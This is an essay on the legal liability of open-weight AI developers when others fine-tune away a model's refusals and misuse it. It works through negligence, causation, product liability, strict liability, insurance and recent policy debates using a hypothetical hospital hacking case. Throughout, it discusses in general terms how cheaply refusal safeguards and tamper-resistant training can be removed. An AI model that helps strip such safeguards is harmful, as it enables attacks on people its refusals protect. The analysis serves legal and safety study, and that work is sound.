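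A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the warnings would have kept a sensible captain in port. TAR is new but hardly available in this sense, because it would badly damage a developer's model while giving little protection. The case fits testing better, because small developers can run a basic test with FAR.AI's free software. A jury could find a company careless for skipping such a test even if every competitor had skipped it too. Data filtering lies somewhere in between, since a developer about to train a new model can afford it, but one whose model is finished would have to start again.

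Industry custom is also changing, which will make inaction harder to defend. OpenAI and Thinking Machines now test fine-tuned versions of their models, and Z.ai recommends doing so. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey say that when cautious developers and industry bodies publish standards like these, courts may use them to judge other developers. They advise developers to consider, among other practices, releasing models in a way that minimises the chance of others removing the safeguards.

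The date of release matters because courts judge negligence by what a company knew, or should have known, at the time. A developer that built TAR into a model in September 2024 could have said it was relying on the best published evidence. That would have been much harder to argue after Qi and colleagues published their re-test that December.

### Would the precaution have prevented the death?

The family must next show that the company's carelessness led to the death. Showing that the stranger used its model is not enough. If the carelessness was leaving out a safeguard, the family has to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented the attack. In an ordinary civil case, "probably" means a chance of more than 50%.

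Research showing that safeguards can be broken helps the developer with this part of the case. If the family argues that the company should have used TAR, the company can reply that the stranger could easily have removed it too.

The invented example shows how a developer could be careless and still escape liability. Before the safeguard, the probability of disaster was 1%. If the safeguard would have cut it to 0.5%, it would have prevented half of the possible disasters. Once a disaster has happened, the chance that the safeguard would have stopped it is therefore:

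1 − (0.5% ÷ 1%) = 50%

| Probability of disaster with the safeguard | Expected harm avoided | Does care require it at $2 million? | Chance it would have stopped this disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $1 million | No | 10% |
| 0.5% | $5 million | Yes | 50% |
| 0.3% | $7 million | Yes | 70% |

In the middle row, the company should have used the safeguard, but the family falls just short of proving that it would have prevented the attack. To win on these figures alone, the family would have to show that the safeguard prevents more than half of attacks.

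Evidence about the actual attacker could change the result in either direction. A teenager who had copied a popular guide to removing refusals might have given up at the first unfamiliar error message, but someone who had already broken several tamper-resistant models would not have.

Courts also relax the usual standard of proof when that standard would defeat too many deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, the judge reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the conduct caused it. According to the Restatement (Third), many courts are also lenient about causation when the defendant clearly behaved badly and the injured person has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could. A family with internal emails showing that the company ignored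 its own test results would probably need less proof that a safeguard would have worked.

If the family argues instead that publishing the weights was careless, it does not have to show that any safeguard would have held, because the stranger could not have fine-tuned weights the company had kept private. The company would then argue that the stranger could have used somebody else's model. This would be a good answer if an equally capable model was already free to download, but not if the company's model was well ahead of the alternatives. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with other open-weight models, and those comparisons could become evidence on this point.

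The family also has to prove which model the stranger used. A company that hosts its own model may have a record of the conversation, but it has none for a copy on somebody else's computer. Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive, since publishing the weights is the riskier choice but makes it harder for victims to trace an attack to the model. Negligence law partly corrects this because a court may find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

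### Does the stranger's crime excuse the company?

Judges once often held that someone else's deliberate crime relieved a careless defendant of liability for the resulting harm. Most American courts now ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the crime. The Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. An earlier edition said that if a defendant is negligent because someone is likely to do a certain thing, the act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime.

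The hospital case fits this rule well. If publishing the model was careless because somebody might remove the refusals and attack a computer network, then the risk that made it careless is the one that came about. If the stranger had instead used the model to write threatening letters to a former partner, the company would have a much better defence, because that risk was not what made the release careless.

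Each published attack on a safeguard makes it harder for a developer to argue that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. A developer that reads the research knows that the method is inexpensive, and anyone can find the resulting models on Hugging Face. The developer's own precautions are also evidence, since training a model to refuse certain requests implies that the developer expected to receive them. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think that public debate about misuse, and the care some leading developers take to prevent it, will help victims show that it was foreseeable. Many of the risks are new, however, which may help developers, because a disaster that has never happened is easier to call unforeseeable.

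The outcome could still depend on the state. Some courts require the crime to have been especially easy to foresee, and some refuse to hold a company liable for enabling even a foreseeable crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a "nebulous and pliable concept" that judges sometimes use to reach the result they think is fair.

A safeguard that was hard to remove would help its developer here as well as on the question of care. If removing it took a specialist team and several million dollars, a court could more easily accept that the developer had not expected an ordinary criminal to do it. A weak safeguard doesn't help the developer in this way, especially if researchers have already published instructions for breaking it.

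### Is a free download a product?

The family could also sue under product liability, a separate set of rules for businesses that sell or distribute defective products. Ramakrishnan writes that no state's courts have clearly resolved whether software in general is a product. A California court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that Character's chatbot was a product.

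Another question is whether publishing an open-weight model counts as commercial distribution. The rules can cover products given away to promote a business, so the company need not have charged for the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that publishes weights for commercial advantage could arguably fall under product liability, while a developer with no such motive almost certainly would not. European law draws a similar line. Ramakrishnan also warns that extending the rules to non-commercial releases could expose a hobbyist who puts a downloaded model into a free app, because product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution.

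If the model is a product, the family would probably argue that its design was defective. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that the 1998 Restatement on product liability moved such claims to a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence than to liability without fault. Under this test, the injured person must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A version of the model trained with TAR would be a poor candidate because it can barely do arithmetic. A version trained on filtered data would be a better candidate for dangerous biology, though probably not for the hacking skills in the hospital case.

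An article in Lawfare argues that product liability focuses on unsafe features and gives less weight to the conduct of the people who made them. The difference could matter to the family if the model looked much like its competitors but the company had cancelled its tests to meet a launch date, because a negligence claim would focus the trial on that decision.

### When somebody removes the guard

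A developer sued over its product would also argue that the stranger had turned it into a different product. New York's highest court accepted a very broad version of this defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. The court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when somebody substantially alters a product by destroying a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. It applied the rule to negligence as well as product liability. In New York, a developer could argue that removing a model's refusals is just like cutting the hole in the gate.

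Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court reached a different result. Someone had removed the guard above a forklift driver's seat, but there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to work without it. The court let the claim go ahead so that a jury could decide whether a forklift with a removable guard was reasonably safe.

An open-weight model partly resembles both machines. Its developer does not want anyone to remove the refusals, just as the maker of the moulding machine did not want anyone to cut its gate. But the developer publishes the weights so that people can change them, often under a licence that permits any change, and the same fine-tuning software used to teach a model a company's house style can remove its refusals. The forklift is probably the closer comparison for a model whose refusals are this easy to remove.

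Other states protect manufacturers less than New York did in *Robinson*. Under the 1998 Restatement, a foreseeable modification is one factor in deciding whether the design was defective and what caused the injury. Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as ordinary use, because it changes what a model will do and how risky it is. That would strengthen the case against the person who fine-tuned the model, but the developer might still have been careless to make fine-tuning so easy.

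### Liability without carelessness

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that developers of the most powerful models should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their systems cause no matter how careful they had been. Weil compares training such models to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

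This test fits the hospital case poorly because the stranger was clearly not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and that powerful models may soon be too common to qualify.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about incentives. Weil argues that if a model does more good than harm, its developer should be able to pay for the harm and still make a profit. Ramakrishnan replies that developers do not collect all the benefits of what they make, so charging them for all the harm would discourage some useful work. His objection is stronger for open weights, since a developer that gives a model away collects very little of its value.

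### Claiming too much for a safeguard

A developer can make its legal position worse by exaggerating what a safeguard does. Suppose the company had announced that nobody could fine-tune away its model's refusals, and a hosting site relied on this and stopped checking modified versions. Under the Restatement (Second), someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm when another person reasonably relies on it, including harm to others whom the reliance foreseeably endangers. The family would have to show that the hosting site's checks would have stopped the stranger, which could be difficult, but the claim would not depend on whether a better safeguard existed.

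Even if nobody relied on the announcement, the family could use it as evidence that the company knew people might try to remove the refusals and thought it important to stop them. If the company's own tests had already shown the safeguard failing, a jury might find the company reckless and award punitive damages. Qi and colleagues advise claiming only what thorough tests support, which is also good legal advice. A company that said only that its safeguard had resisted 500 steps of certain kinds of fine-tuning would have promised nothing about the stranger's attack.

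Companies may respond by not testing. Ramakrishnan warns that tort law can discourage developers from investigating dangers and disclosing them, because the records may later help victims prove causation or show that the company knew. A worst-case fine-tuning test produces this kind of record. A result showing little danger is good evidence of care, but one showing serious danger may be the most damaging document at trial if the company released the model anyway. Skipping the test is also risky, since *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a court may consider that careless in itself. Ramakrishnan thinks the underlying problem needs regulation in which the government or independent experts make sure that developers investigate the risks.

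### Guns, poisoned capsules and software

Open-weight developers sometimes compare themselves to companies that sell ordinary products that criminals misuse. The comparison to gun makers is the hardest to answer, because gun makers have often avoided liability. Some courts have ruled that they owe no duty to people shot by criminals, and since 2005 a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, has blocked most such suits, with some exceptions. Congress wrote that statute for the firearms industry, so it does not protect AI developers. An ordinary shooting is also a poor match for the hospital case because the criminal does not have to alter the gun.

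Chicago's 2024 lawsuit against the gun maker Glock is a closer match. The city argued that Glock should have changed the design of pistols that people can turn into machine guns by attaching a small, cheap device. Like the pistol, a model with weak refusals becomes much more dangerous after a quick modification that its maker knows about and does not want. But Chicago could point to a physical part that Glock might redesign, while the developer of an open-weight model may have no comparable fix that leaves the model useful.

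*United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, gives victims more help. Florida's highest court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Publishing weights makes access easier than any lapse in laboratory security would. But millions of people have good uses for an open-weight model, which hardly anyone has for anthrax, so a court would have much more to consider before deciding that the developer should have withheld the weights.

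In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a Tylenol capsule that somebody had laced with cyanide. The package had three tamper-resistant features, including a seal over the mouth of the bottle. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court ruled for the manufacturer, accepting that no package could be completely tamper-proof. A developer could cite this case to show that the law requires reasonable resistance rather than a perfect safeguard. But the seals also gave a careful customer a chance to notice tampering before taking a capsule, while a hospital has no similar chance when a stranger alters a model at home.

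Software makers have traditionally avoided most liability for flaws in their programs, partly because licences limit what customers can claim and partly because the losses are often purely financial. Neither reason would help the company against a patient's family, who signed no licence and are suing over a death. The comparison to a word processor, which opponents of SB 1047 often made, is a better defence for models that do ordinary things. A word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to hurt people, so its maker has little to guard against. The comparison weakens as models get better at work that only experts could do before, and it is weakest for a developer whose own tests showed that its model could do such work.

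## How should responsibility be divided between developers and modifiers?

In the hospital case, the patient's family sued the company because nobody could find the stranger. If someone had found him or her, the family could have sued both, since a court can hold two parties liable for the same death. The dispute over open-weight models is therefore mostly about whether the developer should ever share responsibility with the person who removed the safeguards, and for what.

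### Leaving it to the modifier

The case for holding only the modifier responsible is strongest when the modifier is a competent organisation making its own choices. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its newest model. The university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks that no court would make the developer pay unless it had reason to expect carelessness, and that a rule making it pay could discourage developers from sharing models for useful work.

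Opponents of SB 1047 applied similar reasoning to crime. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* gives the example of terrorists weaponizing drone navigation software, and argues that only those who intentionally misuse AI should be responsible. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur quoted in *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, Ng said, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) urged officials to hold bad actors to account "rather than blaming the tools".

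Liability also burdens open developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that a closed developer can limit its exposure to an uncertain liability rule by controlling how people use its model. An open developer has fewer ways to limit its exposure under the same rule.

Ng's example is an objection only to a rule that makes developers liable for all harm. SB 1047 required reasonable care, and a motor maker held to that standard could still make large motors. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, asked why the AI industry should escape responsibility however great the harm, when no other industry does.

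There is little direct evidence that liability stops open releases. Ramaswamy and Perault think early hostility from policymakers probably discouraged American developers and helped China take the lead, but they infer this from the order of events. When Meta suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed, it cited safety, according to AI Frontiers. American companies released Llama and gpt-oss while subject to negligence law. The modifier-only position would be stronger if somebody documented useful models that developers withheld for fear of lawsuits, and it becomes weaker with each inexpensive precaution that works.

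Under this rule, the victims would usually bear the loss. A person who strips out a model's refusals for $50 is often anonymous and unlikely to have the money to compensate a hospital. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that modifiers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical. Many modifiers commit no crime themselves but upload an uncensored model that someone else uses to commit one. The rule would give those uploaders a reason to be careful, but it would give developers no legal reason to take even a cheap precaution such as filtering their training data.

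### Shields and safe harbours

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a version of this position, recommending a federal law that would not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party’s unlawful conduct involving their models", as Lawfare reports. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the statutory protection for gun makers. By contrast, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would create a federal liability framework and give chatbot developers a duty of care, according to Latham & Watkins.

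Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes a grey area in the White House proposal. If the company in the hospital case had cancelled its safety tests, the family's lawsuit would concern both the company's own conduct and the stranger's crime. Jenner & Block notes that states could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers, so the effect on such a lawsuit would depend on how Congress worded the shield.

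Other proposals offer narrower protection. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Few leading models would qualify, because most come from companies that hope to gain business by publishing them. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) draws on the law on donated food and blood. Judges traditionally gave donors no special treatment, but legislatures later added limited safe harbours. The federal one for food donors, for example, does not cover gross negligence. A similar rule for models could protect a volunteer who made an honest mistake but not a company that ignored its own alarming test results.

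*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* defends limited liability more broadly, noting that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers benefited from waivers. Ramakrishnan cites research that credits a liability shield with reviving the American vaccine market. But Congress paired its shield for childhood vaccines with a fund that compensates people the vaccines injure. A shield for AI developers without such a fund could leave the patient's family with nothing.

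### Making developers answer for missing precautions

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. The Drupal project is not responsible when somebody uses its code to run a fraudulent website, but it is responsible for how it handles reported security flaws. Similarly, a model's developer controls training, testing and release, while a company that builds a product on the model controls what the product can access. Buytaert compares this to drink-driving, where the law places duties on both drivers and bars. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer then causes a crash.

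This approach makes the original developer responsible for harm that reasonable safeguards would have prevented, roughly as negligence law already does. If nobody can find the modifier, the developer compensates the victim only if its own carelessness led to the harm. Otherwise, the victim gets nothing. A cheap safeguard that stopped most attackers would greatly strengthen this approach, since victims could argue that the developer should have used it. That argument becomes harder to make each time someone breaks a safeguard.

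A duty to use safeguards could encourage developers to adopt ones that appear effective but aren't. Suppose California had required tamper-resistant training in September 2024, when TAR was the leading published method. A developer that complied would have badly damaged its model to add a safeguard that attackers could easily remove. Weil made a related objection to SB 1047, warning that developers would ask what they had to do to comply instead of what would make their systems safe. Regulators could avoid much of this by giving credit only for test results. A developer should get no credit for a safeguard that an outside team can easily remove when trying its best.

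The opposite danger is that developers will have no reason to improve safeguards if the failure of every known method excuses them. A company that paid for research and found a method that worked would then be obliged to use it. Tamper-resistant training is absent from the 2025 reports that Casper and colleagues examined, which is consistent with this worry, although the methods' poor results and high costs are enough to explain it. The excuse does less damage if it covers only the missing safeguard and not the decision to publish, because a company that cannot responsibly publish its best model until it can protect it has a commercial reason to fund the research.

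Weil would deal with both problems through strict liability. Because a developer would have to pay for harm regardless of its precautions, it would benefit only from safeguards that work, not from those that merely look good. Victims could also recover damages from the developer when the modifier has disappeared. Weil has suggested subsidies to address the objection that developers collect only part of a model's benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular risky ability, because the developer would receive the money either way.

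### Harm too large for the developer to pay

Neither negligence nor strict liability works well when the possible harm is much greater than the developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company worth $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss, first for everyone and then for the company under strict liability. The company can lose no more than the $5 billion it has.

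| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to everyone | Total expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive because it can escape liability by taking enough care. This is true if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company would then pay $50 million and owe nothing, instead of facing an expected $60 million with the basic programme. But a court that weighed costs against benefits would require the comprehensive programme,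 which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The company would still save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance. The required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous abilities, and a state agency would set the minimum. An insurer would also have a reason to examine a model before its release and refuse to cover a reckless plan. In Ramakrishnan's example, if premiums matched the risk under strict liability, the advanced programme would become the company's cheapest choice once its insurance coverage and assets together exceeded $8 billion, and the comprehensive programme would become the cheapest once they exceeded $37.5 billion.

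Insurance on that scale might be hard to buy. Ramakrishnan notes that general-purpose models have so many possible misuses that developers would struggle to insure against them. Open weights make this harder, because an insurer cannot see who is using the copies and the developer earns no fee from each use to cover the premium. For risks that cannot be insured, Weil would impose punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that shows a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money.

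Ramakrishnan also sees a case for a government scheme to compensate people injured by AI, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment. He would not make victims win a lawsuit first, and he doubts that such a scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. A scheme like this could pay the patient's family even if nobody ever identified the stranger or the model. But if taxpayers funded it, it would give developers no added reason to take care, so it would need to work alongside liability or regulation.

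### Shifting responsibility when removal is hard

One response to Brooks's complaint about attackers with ten million dollars would be to shift responsibility to the modifier once removing the safeguard takes a stated amount of effort. Nobody has yet proposed a complete version of this idea, but parts of it have appeared. Brookings called it a real problem that the May 2024 version of SB 1047 let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking on its liability. The final bill moved responsibility to anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning. Zhang sees the EU's rules on substantial modification as a step towards giving fine-tuners their own responsibility.

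These legal rules are based on how much the modifier changed or spent, which is a poor measure of how good the safeguard was. An incompetent attacker might spend a million dollars removing a safeguard that a better one could remove for $50, and the larger sum should not excuse the developer. The rule would need to use the cost of the cheapest known removal method, including data and skilled work.

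A rule based on that measure would reward lasting protection, because a developer could escape responsibility only by making its safeguard harder to remove. Those still able to remove it would often be organisations that victims could identify and sue. But some would be governments or criminal groups that never pay, and victims would get nothing if responsibility had passed to one of them.

A rule that excuses developers whose safeguards pass a durability test is hard to apply when modified models are shared. If a wealthy group spends $2 million removing a safeguard and uploads the result, a teenager can then use the model for free. If the developer is not responsible for what the teenager does, the public has no protection from a model whose safeguard passed the test, but if it is responsible, even a very durable safeguard gives it little relief. A fair compromise might be to excuse the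 developer only if it also looked for such copies and asked hosting sites to remove them.

A fixed threshold would also give developers no reason to exceed it. Juries in many states can already divide fault by percentages, so they could assign the developer a smaller share the harder its safeguards were to remove. In some of those states, each defendant pays only its own share, so a missing modifier's share would go unpaid.

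This position is mostly hypothetical for now. The published attacks on TAR and the filtered models cost so little that responsibility would stay with the developer under any sensible threshold. The position would start to matter in practice if several outside teams tried to remove a safeguard from a strong model and could not do it for less than, say, a million dollars.

### Judging the decision to publish

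If safeguards do not last, a developer can assess its model as though it had none and ask whether it should publish the weights at all. Weil defends this approach, arguing that the law should make developers restrict access to a model unless they are confident it could not cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. Bengio (2024), a computer scientist and lifelong supporter of open source, wrote that he does not see openness as an end in itself. He pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material, against its developer's terms of use.

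This position depends less than the others on progress in safeguards research. The developer pays if releasing the model was unreasonable, even if no known safeguard would have stopped the attacker. If the release was reasonable and the modifier cannot pay, victims bear the loss. The rule encourages developers to test modified copies, delay releases and keep their most dangerous models on their own servers. It also gives them a reason to test too lightly to find problems, so outsiders should carry out some of the tests.

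By early August, 235 companies had signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibiting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

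Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never sought a ban. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders, citing biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. Both sides have obvious commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. But evidence can partly settle the disagreement. If open models helped defenders find and fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, that would weaken the case for withholding models that can hack, but not the case for withholding models that could help make a virus.

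The two sides are closer on testing than on restrictions. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but would accept, if necessary, compulsory outside evaluations and a documented release decision. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. His standard makes the public bear most of the uncertainty, which is reasonable for ordinary models but a poor rule for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, because nobody could recall the weights once the evidence became clear.

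### Harm beyond what is already possible

Buytaert's first condition is a test of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and sources. Ramaswamy and Perault praise the July 2024 federal report on open weights for taking this approach by assessing the risk that open weights add beyond that of proprietary models.

How much danger an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with an equally capable closed model that has filters and account checks, but almost none compared with another open model that people can already download. Developers naturally prefer the second comparison, but it is a poor way to divide blame. Suppose five companies publish equally dangerous models in the same month and a criminal uses one of them. Each company can say that the criminal would otherwise have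 used one of the other four. If that excuses every company, none of them is responsible for a danger they created together.

California's highest court faced a similar problem with drugs in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan cites. It let a woman who could not identify the maker of the drug that injured her sue several manufacturers, each of which could owe damages in proportion to its market share. A court could try the same with models that victims cannot trace, but market share based on downloads would be a poor guide to which model criminals use. Blaming only the first company to release a model at a new level of danger would be simpler, and it would encourage companies to wait for somebody else to go first. That incentive would work only if all the leading developers faced the same rule.

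### When the developer is in China

Many leading open-weight developers are beyond the reach of American liability law. Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that in some weeks of 2025 Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI use. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier in July 2026, the Trump administration weighed measures against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An American victim could sue a Chinese developer but might never collect damages if the company has no assets in the United States.

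This gives American developers a good argument against strict rules at home. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one. If an American company withheld a model weaker than the best Chinese one, most people who wanted its abilities could download a Chinese model instead, so Buytaert's second condition would not be met. The argument does not apply to a company whose model is well ahead of the Chinese ones or has a dangerous skill they lack.

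National laws can still apply to people who host, modify or use Chinese models within the country. Buytaert would make hosting sites responsible for showing where a model came from, and product builders responsible for what the model can access. Airbnb and DoorDash could have such duties wherever the models they use were made. These duties would reduce accidents and careless use, but would do little about a criminal running a downloaded copy at home. Amodei likewise argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about the people he worries about, because they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

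Amodei concludes that mandatory testing would work only if it were global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. A Chinese developer will sometimes hold back a model for safety, as Z.ai did when it voluntarily delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks. According to Zhang, China's rules on generative AI offer a basis for dividing responsibility, but they do not yet include a specific way to assign blame when someone else's fine-tuning causes harm.
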